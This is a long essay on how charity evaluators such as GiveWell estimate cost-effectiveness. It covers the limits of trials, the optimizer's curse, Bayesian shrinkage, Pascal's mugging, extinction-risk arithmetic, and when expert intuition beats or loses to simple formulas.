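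Suppose nets reduce malaria by 50 per cent in villages where mosquitoes bite indoors at night, but by only 10 per cent where they bite outdoors in the evening. If mosquitoes bite indoors in 80 per cent of the villages in a trial, the average reduction will be 42 per cent. In a province where they bite indoors in only 20 per cent of villages, the same nets will reduce malaria by 18 per cent. The trial is sound, but anyone who applies its result to the province will expect more than twice the true benefit.

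The 42 per cent carries over only if the things that strengthen or weaken the effect are present in the same proportions in the new place. Otherwise planners need to know what those things are and how common they are to adjust the figure. The programme must also reach people in much the same way as in the trial. Planners can learn about these conditions from insect surveys and knowledge of how nets work, but not from the trial's average. Deaton and Cartwright warn that "credibility in estimation can lead to incredibility in use", because a trial needs few assumptions about how a programme works, and so planners learn little from it about where else the programme will work.

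*When randomization is not enough* makes the same point about beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs that have had different results in different trials. It uses Cartwright's idea that a treatment has a stable capacity that takes effect only in the right conditions, as a seed can become a tree only in fertile soil.

Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, measured how much results vary between studies. According to *Generalisability*, a chapter in an online book on trial design, Vivalt collected 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of development programme. For a typical programme and outcome, using one study to predict whether the effect in another would be positive or negative would give the right answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

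Predicting the size of the effect is harder still. In slides on the same research, Vivalt reported a typical error of more than twice the average effect, though the slides' figures differ somewhat from the published ones. Random differences in who was sampled explained only 9 per cent of the variation.

The 61 per cent figure is an average across 20 types of programme, weak and strong, so it doesn't show how often nets work. When a programme has almost no effect, small differences between studies will often flip the sign of the result. GiveWell also pools many trials of nets, adjusts for insecticide resistance, and has checked the results of net campaigns within the DRC. But a funder with one promising trial from one country should expect the next result to be quite different.

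Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for the size of the studies. A programme that works in a small test may therefore have less effect when a health ministry takes it over. Accounting for such features of the studies does, however, make the results noticeably more predictable.

In the online discussion *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut out to be?*, a commenter who appears to be Vivalt wrote that geography had little or no effect on the results, but the details of how a programme was carried out did. If so, repeating a trial in every country would be less useful than finding out what the successful programmes did differently.

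Deaton and Cartwright want researchers to combine trials with other evidence and ask why a programme works, not to run fewer trials. Other critics want more of the kind of evidence that trials provide. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, complains that early effective altruists repackaged the work of development economists, who had been running trials for years. Scharpf, who founded a social enterprise making menstrual pads in Rwanda, says that "spreadsheet confidence" is no substitute for hard evidence. This is a fair warning about hits-based estimates, but a weak objection to GiveWell's trial-based estimate for nets. Scharpf isn't against numbers either, and in arguing for the pads she cites the 18 per cent of women and girls who miss school or work because they can't afford them.

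### Justice and dignity on one scale

A charity evaluator could know every effect of a programme and still disagree with a critic about how good the programme is. Gabriel describes two villages in different countries that have never heard of each other. A donor can divide her money equally between them and do a lot of good, or give it all to one village and do slightly more. People in the other village won't resent this, because they will never find out. Someone who cares only about total welfare has no reason to divide the money, but many people think it is unfair for one village to get everything.

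A calculation can include this kind of fairness. Gabriel suggests that effective altruists use equality to break ties, or offer separate rankings that give extra weight to helping the worst off. A donor who counted a benefit to the poorest people as worth twice the same benefit to others would rank some charities differently. Such a calculation includes more values but still adds them up.

The argument from incommensurability is that some values can't be added together because they have no common unit. Suppose a donor can't say whether it is better to fund bed nets or a legal clinic that wins back land for evicted families. If the two were equally good, one extra net should make the nets the better option. Yet the donor still can't rank them after learning that the gift would buy ten more nets. It therefore seems that neither option was better to begin with, and that they weren't equally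 good either. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurability.

But the donor may hesitate because they are unsure how much good the clinic does, rather than because the two goods can't be ranked. Similarly, someone who can't tell which of two distant mountains is higher won't be helped by learning that one is a centimetre taller than the map says, even though one of them is in fact higher.

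Crary objects more fundamentally that effective altruists are mistaken to compare outcomes from an impartial viewpoint. Consequentialists sometimes call this viewpoint "the point of view of the universe". A person who takes it sets aside their own attachments and sees everyone's good neutrally, which consequentialists assume gives a clearer view of what matters.

Crary draws on a group of philosophers who worked in Oxford during and after the Second World War, including Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. They allowed for the view that values are real features of the world that only someone with the right moral sensitivity can recognise. To see that a form of help is humiliating, for example, an observer needs some feeling for what humiliation is. If that is true of values in general, then a person who sets aside all such sensitivity loses sight of what matters rather than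 seeing it more fairly, and will probably read their own moral preferences into what is left.

Crary then argues that there is no such thing as "the most good" for effective altruists to do. A good person aims to improve other people's wellbeing, among other things, but sometimes the right thing is to give people what they are owed, even if that improves wellbeing less. She denies that the result is then morally worse. On her view, wellbeing is a goal within morality, not a standard outside it for judging everything else. She concludes that effective altruists can't fix their bias against political change by improving their methods, because judging an attempt to change a society's norms requires the engaged moral understanding that they try to set aside.

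An effective altruist could accept the point about sensitivity and still use numbers. A person may need moral understanding to recognise humiliation, but once they recognise it, they can ask how many people a policy humiliates. Moral sensitivity can also be mistaken. McMahan points out that slave drivers acted in line with what most people around them believed, and that the people who first challenged such beliefs were ridiculed. Crary's stronger point is that what we owe people is not simply one more good to produce. Better data won't answer that objection, because it is about values.

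Crary also claims, with little evidence, that campaigners who don't understand the political and economic forces behind factory farms can help close them only by accident. Yet she accepts that the reforms effective altruists support can reduce many animals' pain and might even hasten the end of the industry. Only evidence can show whether they will hasten it.

The usual reply to all these arguments is that charities have limited money. Chappell discusses a claim by the head of Oxfam's British branch that favouring countries where schooling is cheap would abandon children in South Sudan. Chappell supposes that the money for educating 100 children there could educate 1,000 in Bangladesh. Spending it in South Sudan would then leave 900 more children without schooling. Helping some children in every country makes it easy to overlook the children a charity hasn't helped, because it may feel like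 leaving nobody out.

This reply is strong when the benefits are of the same kind. It is weaker against someone who thinks that the worst-off children have the strongest claim, and it doesn't show that land rights and children's lives can be measured on the same scale. A donor who has to choose between two things must give something up, but can do so without first deciding that one is better.

Counting can help even without a common scale. Suppose a funder has 10,000 dollars for each of two countries, and wants to pay for legal aid in one and bed nets in the other. Nets would save two lives in either country, but legal aid would win five land cases in the first and only one in the second. Funding legal aid in the first country and nets in the second would therefore win four more cases than the opposite plan and save the same number of lives. Anyone who values both should prefer the first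 plan, and can do so without deciding how many cases are worth one life.

If one plan would win more cases but save fewer lives, the funder has to make a judgement. An evaluator who thinks the goods are incommensurable should therefore report both numbers without a total. This is a case for less measurement, since GiveWell would have to drop its moral weights and so lose the single ranking that makes its advice easy to follow.

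### When the metric takes over

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is more concerned with how numbers affect the people who use them. His article *Value Capture* (2024) describes people with rich and subtle values who enter a setting that offers a simpler version of those values, usually as a number, and start to follow the simpler version instead. For example, a person buys a fitness tracker to be healthier and ends up caring about the step count, even on days when a swim or a rest would be better.

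Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) asks why points are fun in games but draining at work. Players can drop a game's goal after an evening, but a school ranking or a grade average is much harder to drop because other people use it to make decisions. Nguyen also explains that large institutions like such numbers because people who know nothing about each other's circumstances can easily share them, since whoever produced the numbers removed most of that detail. A person who adopts such a number as a goal therefore takes on a value that suits an institution's needs and may not suit their own life.

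This could easily happen to donors. Someone who starts out wanting poor families to have good lives may come to care only about getting the lowest cost per life saved.

Rubenstein raised a similar worry in 2016, arguing that effective altruists learn a "hidden curriculum" of lessons that nobody teaches on purpose. They come to see themselves as heroic rescuers, to treat doing good as an individual project, to think they needn't listen to the people they help, and to regard anger as out of place. A child's death from malaria then looks to them like bad luck, when it may be partly the fault of a corrupt government that has drained the health budget. Rubenstein also suspects that people who want to know how many lives they personally saved will prefer programmes where that number can be estimated.

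Organisations can change in this way too. Crary says that some animal charities have faced pressure to change their missions to fit the evaluators' metrics, and that many have kept quiet about it for fear of losing money.

These accounts are plausible, but there is little evidence that this has happened to effective altruists. Rubenstein says she can't show how far members have absorbed the lessons, and Crary doesn't name the charities. The *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* disputes the idea that effective altruists are cold. It says that those its author knows feel more dismay at strangers' suffering than most people do, but this is also only one person's impression.

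Effective altruists can also point out that donors used metrics before GiveWell existed. Many judged charities by their spending on overheads, which, as Rubenstein agrees, is almost no guide to how much good a charity does. Replacing that figure with cost per life saved is a clear improvement. GiveWell's staff have also kept revising what they count. They moved away from the disability-adjusted life year and changed their moral weights after surveying people in poverty, which suggests that they haven't let the metric completely replace their own judgment. But donors who just follow the list have less reason to think about what GiveWell counts.

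Better measurement won't prevent value capture. Someone with a more accurate step counter could come to pursue step counts instead of health just as easily. Using the number for only some decisions might help, as might spending time with the people a programme serves before looking at its score.

### Headline figures and unlisted harms

People who repeat an estimate also tend to drop its caveats. The philosopher Leif Wenar made this part of his attack on GiveWell in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, a 2024 essay in *Wired*. He objected that GiveWell advertised the lives its recommended charities saved without giving similar prominence to the people they might have harmed. He also thought GiveWell itself hedged the estimates behind its confident headline figures so heavily that donors had little reason to believe them.

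Chappell answered that an estimate is not a claim of certainty. A donor has to give the money to someone, and a rough best guess is a better basis for choosing than no guess. GiveWell's figures can therefore be useful even though it admits they are extremely rough. Even at the low end of GiveWell's range for the malaria death rate, the Ituri grant looks better than giving cash at the benchmark. However, a donor who reads only the headline cost per life doesn't see the range. GiveWell could easily publish it beside the headline figure.

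Chappell's answer doesn't address the complaint about harms, because an estimate can reflect uncertainty properly and still leave out someone who was hurt. GiveWell's estimate for Ituri includes harms only as part of a single adjustment that also covers extra benefits. That may be enough for a donor who cares only about the total, but a donor who believes in side constraints needs to know whether a charity has injured anyone and how, even if it has saved many more people.

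The "rights audit" that Gabriel suggests would meet part of this need. Evaluators would check each programme they recommend for serious harm to particular people or groups, and look much harder at any programme that required such harm. They would gather more information about harms, but would not subtract those harms from the lives saved.

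## How errors enter explicit estimates and how they can be corrected

An evaluator could measure everything that matters about a programme, including its harms, and still get the numbers wrong. Even random mistakes, which make some estimates too high and others too low, can mislead donors. Donors fund the programmes that look best, and a programme can look best partly because someone has overestimated it.

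### Why the top estimate is usually too high

Suppose an evaluator studies ten equally good charities. Each estimate has its own random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. The errors have a standard deviation of one unit, so about two-thirds of them are within one unit of zero. None of the estimates is biased, but the highest of ten such errors averages about 1.5 units, so the charity with the highest estimate will look about that much better than it is.

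Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that people who choose the option with the highest of several uncertain estimates should expect disappointment. The expected disappointment grows as they compare more options. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is on average too high by 0.85 standard deviations with three options and by about two with thirty, according to a textbook that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

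The effect is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one can then rank first without much luck. Smith and Winkler simulated this for three options but made a mistake. In a 2007 correction, they reported an expected overestimate of 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, when the true values are one standard deviation apart.

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the curse makes people too optimistic about the option they choose, but doesn't mean they chose badly. If every estimate is equally rough, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

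Choosing the option with the highest estimate can go wrong when some estimates are much rougher than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are very rough, and when the commenter generated them at random, the highest was 60. Anyone who took the box marked 60 would have got five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box held. Effective altruists risk the same mistake when they compare bed nets, which many trials have tested, with a long list of speculative projects.

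### Adjusting estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what one believed about the quantity before seeing that piece of evidence. Karnofsky recommended this for charity in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If both the true values and the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then:

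adjusted value = m + [s² ÷ (s² + t²)] × (x − m)

Here x is the estimate and t is the standard deviation of its error. The prior mean, m, is how much good one expects from a programme before seeing the estimate, and s is the standard deviation of the prior. The fraction in brackets is how far one should move from m towards x, as a share of the gap between them.

Suppose the good done by programmes is normally distributed, with a mean of 1 unit and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a new programme does 10 units. If the estimate's error is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a Bayesian adjustment lowers the estimate to 5.5. If the error's standard deviation is 3, the adjusted value is only 1.9. A different programme with an estimate of 4 and an error of 0.5 has an adjusted value of 3.4, so it ranks above the first programme when the first estimate's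 error is 3.

More evidence makes the adjustment smaller. If nine independent studies, each with an error of 3, gave an average of 10, the error of that average would be 1 and the adjusted value would rise from 1.9 to 5.5. But this works only if the studies don't share a mistake. Nine estimates that all took their figures for malaria deaths from one faulty model would be much less informative.

Karnofsky also thought that donors who took raw estimates at face value would give charities bad incentives. A charity could attract their donations by choosing a programme with a high theoretical estimate and keeping quiet about how its own work was going.

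GiveWell applies the idea without the formula. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, which it published in December 2023, explains that its staff adjust the inputs they doubt and leave the final figure alone. For example, one study found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult incomes by 10 per cent. GiveWell cut this figure by 87 per cent, to 1.3 per cent, because nobody had replicated the result and it seemed too large given the small effects on schooling.

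Noah Haber, who won a GiveWell contest for criticism of its work, had proposed a stricter method, in which GiveWell would rank programmes by a cautious figure, such as one it thinks the true value has an 80 per cent chance of exceeding. GiveWell replied that this would count the same doubts twice, because its inputs already reflect them. It also finds it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a final cost-effectiveness figure is. But it admits that it can't tell whether its 87 per cent cut is too large or too small, since it never observes the true effect. Adjusting inputs also doesn't help if the model leaves out something important.

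### How much depends on the prior

The beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate shows how much the prior can matter. When Karnofsky wrote, the site in effect added ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, its average, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews would score about 4.0, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.7. Karnofsky recalled that the site had once given its prior more weight, and that little-known beers overtook famous ones when it reduced that weight. BeerAdvocate could calculate its prior from its own data, but nobody has a list of charities' true effects from which to calculate one. It also isn't clear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general.

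David Barry, one of Karnofsky's readers, showed how much the result depends on the assumed spread in cost per life saved. He started with an estimate of about 100 dollars per life saved for charities that treat schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that this figure was among the best 5 per cent. A typical charity would then save a life for about 4,500 dollars if the middle 95 per cent of such charities differ in cost by a factor of 10,000, but for about 260 dollars if they differ by a factor of only 10.

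The shape of the prior matters too. Suppose 99 in 100 programmes do 1 unit of good and the other one does 10. This prior has almost the same mean and standard deviation as the bell curve in the earlier example, but an estimate of 10 with an error of 3 now has an adjusted value of about 5.3 instead of 1.9. Under the bell curve, a programme worth 10 is almost impossible, so the formula attributes most of the high estimate to error. Under the new prior, 1 in 100 programmes is worth 10, so the estimate may well be correct.

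Commenting on Karnofsky's post, Toby Ord agreed that raw estimates need adjusting and said Giving What We Can already did this informally. But he thought the true distribution is sometimes very different from a bell curve. This matters especially for effective altruists, because their main argument for comparing charities is that a few are far better than the rest. If their prior rules out exceptional programmes, they will dismiss evidence for the programmes they most want to find.

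Karnofsky didn't claim to have a formula for the right prior. He thought his intuition drew on far more experience than he could write down, though he admitted that people can use intuition as an excuse to believe what they like. Amodei distinguished a standard of rightness from a decision procedure, commenting that maximising expected value can be the right goal even though writing down all the probabilities and payoffs is often a misleading way to pursue it.

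Correcting for the optimizer's curse takes better calculation, but that calculation needs a prior, which often comes partly from intuition. Evaluators can test that intuition by comparing their estimates for old grants with the results. If programmes they rated at 10 turned out to be worth 3 on average, they know roughly how far to lower similar estimates in future.

### When a simple rule does better

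GiveWell found in 2023 that it had been taking one set of noisy data at face value. To estimate how much insecticide resistance weakens mosquito nets, it averaged the results of tests on mosquitoes in each country. It then reduced the expected effect of nets by 59 per cent in Chad but only 14 per cent in neighbouring Nigeria. GiveWell concluded that much of this difference was probably noise, and that it might have been directing money away from Chad by mistake. A single figure for the whole region might have been more accurate, even though it would have ignored real differences between the countries.

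Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off. Bias is error that comes from wrong or oversimplified assumptions, and variance is error that comes from reacting to chance features of the data. Collins, in *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off*, gives the example of predicting how many pupils will drop out of a school. Leaving out a relevant factor causes bias. Including the school's colours causes variance, because by chance they may seem to matter in the schools already studied. For an estimate of a fixed quantity:

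average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the true effect of nets in each of ten provinces typically differs from the ten-province average by 5 percentage points, and a small study in each province has a standard error of 15 points. If planners use each province's own study, their estimates are unbiased, but the average squared error is 15², or 225. If they use the average of all ten studies for every province, the average squared error is 5² + 15² ÷ 10, or 47.5. The typical error falls from 15 points to about 7, even though the planners have ignored the differences between provinces. If the studies were ten times larger, the separate estimates would be slightly more accurate.

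Simple rules can beat more complex methods for the same reason. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe 20 studies that compared two ways of predicting things such as which of two schools has more drop-outs. One was multiple regression, which uses past data to decide how much weight to give each clue, and the other weighted all clues equally. Regression fitted the past data better, but equal weights predicted more accurately on average. Earlier research suggested that equal weights do well when the outcome is hard to predict, the clues overlap and there are few cases per clue.

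The best-known test of this idea comes from finance. Portfolio optimisation uses past returns to find the mix of investments with the highest expected return for a given risk. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 models on seven datasets, and none consistently beat dividing the money equally. In a 2006 draft, *1/N*, they calculated that the basic model, which investors typically fit to 60 or 120 months of data, would need more than 3,000 months to beat an equal split of 25 assets and more than 6,000 months for 50.

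The draft gives an extreme example of how the model fails. Two assets each return 8 per cent a year, are equally risky and move almost perfectly together, so the best mix is half of each. If an investor mistakenly estimates one return at 9 per cent, the model's best mix becomes 635 per cent of the money in that asset, financed by borrowing the other asset and selling it.

Other researchers blamed the inputs. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argued that short samples of past returns often produce implausible forecasts. In one of its examples, which Collins repeats in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, the five years of data before February 2009 implied that American shares would lose 5.66 per cent a year while bonds gained about 3 per cent. Investors who expected that would not have held shares. Kritzman and colleagues found that optimised portfolios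 did better than equally weighted ones when the forecasts came from longer samples, or even from rough but plausible guesses. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) found that investors with only modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising.

The equal split has held up fairly well. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original tests with data up to 2023. More strategies than before beat the equal split in particular cases, but none did so on every dataset and measure. But as *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) explains, an equal split can beat the portfolio that investors calculate from limited data and still be far from the one they would choose if they knew the true figures.

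Only part of this carries over to charity. DeMiguel and colleagues found that optimising works best when there are few options, plenty of data and a best mix that is much better than an equal split. Among charities, the best choice often is much better. On GiveWell's figures, nets in Ituri do four to five times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly's cash transfers, so a donor who split a gift equally between them would lose about 40 per cent of the good it could do. Investors also spread their money to reduce risk, but a donor who cares only about the expected number of lives saved has no reason to. A donor who splits a gift equally must also still choose which charities to include, since it would be absurd to divide 5,000 dollars among every charity in a country.

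The result is more useful for choosing between programmes with similar estimates. If nets score 16 times the benchmark and another programme scores 15, splitting the money equally achieves only 3 per cent less than giving it all to nets, even if both figures are right. The ranking may well be wrong, and spending months refining it would probably achieve little. Donors can use calculation to find programmes that are clearly better than most, then use a simple rule to divide money among them.

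### Tiny chances of enormous value

Expected value calculations give especially strange results when they multiply a very small probability by a very large number. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for 10 dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people if refused. The target thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but if it has any fixed chance above zero of being true, the stranger can name enough victims to make paying look worthwhile.

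Applying a heavy discount doesn't solve the problem. Even if the target assumes a 99.99 per cent chance that the threat is worthless, paying to prevent a billion units of harm still has an expected value of 100,000 units. Karnofsky answered with the formula for adjusting estimates. He set the prior mean at 0 and its standard deviation at 1, and assumed that the error in the stranger's claim is as large as the claim itself. A claim of X units then has an adjusted value of X ÷ (X² + 1). Above 1 unit, the adjusted value falls as the claim grows, from about 0.1 for a claim of 10 units to about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000.

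This answer depends on the prior being a bell curve, and Ord thought a different shape was correct here. A larger threat has a lower expected value only if its probability falls faster than the stakes rise. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that the stranger can harm 1,000 people. If the chance of harming a million is below one in a trillion, the larger threat has a lower expected value. If the chance is higher than that, the stranger gains by exaggerating. It seems reasonable to think that the probability falls very quickly, because anyone can invent a larger number, but this is a judgement about the world and does not follow from the formula.

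A firm rule against paying such people is a better guide than a calculation made on the spot. Someone known to pay whenever the numbers are big enough will soon attract more muggers. A careful calculation could include this effect, but the rule protects people who can't quickly find the flaw in an argument.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a harder problem, because it remains even when everyone knows the exact probabilities. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working, which looks like an excellent trade. Each further trade again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises an unimaginably long life, but the chance that it works is less than one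 in 10²¹, and the person will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that all three ways out are hard to accept. The first is recklessness, which means being willing to give up any guaranteed benefit, however good, for any chance, however tiny, of a large enough prize. The second is timidity, which sometimes means refusing a slightly riskier option however much better its prize is. The third is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which makes it very hard to use "better than" for choosing.

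Many people would choose timidity, but it has problems too. One version caps how valuable an outcome can be, so each extra happy life adds less as the total nears the cap. The value of saving someone today could then depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant.

Under another version, people ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. Suppose that on each trip a driver has a 1 in 10 million chance of a crash in which only a seat belt would save them. A driver who ignores that chance will never wear the belt, yet over 50,000 trips the risk adds up to 0.5 per cent. The driver could instead apply the threshold to a lifetime of driving, but would then need a principle for deciding which choices to group together.

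The probabilities in this dilemma are already exact, so more accurate estimates can't settle it. People have to decide which conclusion they find least bad, and their moral intuitions are the main evidence they have. A donor who refuses to stake everything on a one in 10²¹ chance may therefore have made no arithmetic mistake.

### Estimating the value of preventing extinction

Arguments for working to prevent human extinction can look like Pascal's mugging, because they often combine a small reduction in risk with a vast number of future people. Many effective altruists reply that the risk itself isn't tiny. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six over the next century. One donor's effect on that risk may be tiny, but so is one voter's effect on an election, and people don't usually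 consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging.

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that common estimates are still far too high. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that people saved from extinction this century could still die out in the next. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth one unit, and the risk is the same in every later century. Then:

expected gain = reduction in this century's risk ÷ risk in each later century

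Suppose a project cuts the risk that humanity won't survive this century from 20 to 19 per cent. If each later century also carries a 20 per cent risk, the expected gain is 0.01 ÷ 0.2, or a twentieth of a century. If the later risk is only 0.01 per cent per century, the expected gain is 100 centuries. People who believe humanity will always face great danger therefore have less reason to expect an enormous benefit from surviving this century.

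In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad also criticises estimates that assume a small cut in the total risk over all future time. For humanity to have even a one in a million chance of lasting another billion years, the average risk would have to fall to about 1 in 700,000 per century. A seemingly small cut may thus require making millions of centuries extremely safe. Thorstad adds that some estimates ignore other causes of extinction, or assume that the population will grow as large as resources allow.

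Defenders often reply that humanity is passing through a "time of perils". On this view, dangerous technologies have made the present unusually risky, but later generations will be much safer, perhaps because they will govern themselves better or settle other planets. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall soon enough or far enough. In the example, even if the risk fell to 1 per cent, the project would be worth one century rather than 100.

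People who are unsure can give some weight to both possibilities. With a 1 per cent chance that later risk falls to 0.01 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent, the project is worth about 1.05 centuries. That is 21 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent chance. The calculation is legitimate, and 1 per cent isn't a tiny probability. But the longer the imagined future, the smaller the chance needed to dominate the result, and eventually the donor faces Beckstead and Thomas's dilemma again.

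The case for reducing extinction risk doesn't have to depend on the distant future. About 8 billion people are alive now, so cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation. If that cost 10 billion dollars, each life saved would cost 125 dollars, far less than GiveWell's estimates for nets. If the same money cut the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the cost would be 12,500 dollars per life, and nets would be better value. Thorstad's corrections don't show which figure is closer, so for now the answer depends on the judgement of people who study these risks.

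## When expert hunches are accurate

When there is too little evidence for a reliable calculation, donors have to trust somebody's judgement. People with long experience often seem to know things, such as when a burning house is about to collapse, without being able to explain how they know. Researchers can check such a hunch against what happens, which they can't do with a moral intuition.

### How fire commanders decide

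In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein studied how officers in charge of fire crews choose what to do within seconds. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience, each about one difficult fire. The interviews covered 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. At more than 80 per cent of these points, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew what usually works. Klein had expected the officers to compare two options, but he found signs of any comparison at fewer than 12 per cent of the points.

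On Klein's account, when a commander recognizes a situation, one plausible action comes to mind as a hunch. The commander then tests it by spending a few seconds deliberately imagining carrying it out. For example, a commander might think of sending a crew up the stairs, picture the stairs burning through before the crew returns, and order a ladder to the window instead.

The interviews show how officers remember making their decisions, but not whether another action would have worked better. Researchers in this field also tend to count someone as an expert if that person's colleagues say so, which is a weaker test than measuring the person's results.

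### The two conditions

Klein later spent several years comparing views with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for showing how intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they concluded that people develop skilled hunches only under two conditions. First, the situation must contain cues that reliably go with what happens next. Second, the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

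Both conditions held for a group of nurses in a newborn intensive care unit. The nurses could often tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. When researchers asked about particular cases, they found a range of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the cues, and the researchers turned them into a training course. Kahneman and Klein explain such skill using the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

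Cues can be regular without making the outcome certain. A good poker player loses many hands but learns which bets pay off over time. Picking shares is harder to learn, because if public information showed that a share was cheap, other investors would already have bought it and raised the price. Long-term political forecasting seems to be just as hard. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked experts' predictions for years and found that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

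Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had frequent hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

People can feel just as sure when both conditions are missing. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and after each interview he was convinced he knew how the candidate would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt as sure as before about each new candidate. Confidence depends largely on whether the information forms a consistent picture, and a few unreliable facts can easily do that.

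People often answer an easier question than the one they were asked. When told that a university student read fluently at age four, they tend to guess that her grades are equally impressive, although early reading only weakly predicts university grades. A donor charmed by a charity's director may likewise judge the charity's work by how much they like the director.

### Experts against formulas

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well experts, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success or violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the experts had.

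*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas, mostly from psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 studies, experts did better in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate, which is a modest advantage. They are also much cheaper to use than experts.

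The formulas don't need to be sophisticated. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes brought together five comparisons, including one of his own. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and the actual outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Prediction | Human judges | Formula imitating each judge | Clues weighted equally | Weights fitted to past cases |
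|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses by a hidden rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | none given |

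The second column of figures shows the strangest result, which is that formulas built to imitate judges predicted better than the judges themselves. Researchers based each formula on how much weight a judge seemed to give each clue. The likely explanation is that people are inconsistent. They may judge the same case differently on different days, whereas a formula always gives the same answer.

Fitted weights clearly beat equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 861 cases and 11 clues. We would expect this from the bias-variance trade-off, and Dawes says fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per clue to be worth using.

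The figure of 0.19 is less certain than the others. It comes from the admissions committee's ratings of only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted. Students it had rated poorly were missing from the comparison, which probably makes its judgement look worse than it was.

Of the cases in the table, people did well only on the ellipses, which was also the only case where the rule was perfectly regular and people learned the right answer after every attempt. This fits Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, though adding up the three clues with equal weights still worked better than people's judgments.

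Kahneman and Klein think formulas have the greatest advantage over people when the cues are weak, because people struggle to detect faint patterns and apply them consistently. Formulas also do better when the cues are so reliable that most human mistakes come from lapses of attention. But the studies contain no clear example of experts missing a strong, simple cue that a formula used.

### What people add to a formula

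People still have to choose what goes into the formula. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features, and rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived. But a statistical model using the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival, so the doctors knew which features to look for but combined them badly.

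Machine-learning programs can now pick out useful features from images and text on their own, so people have less of an advantage at this than they did in 1979. People still have to decide which outcome is worth predicting.

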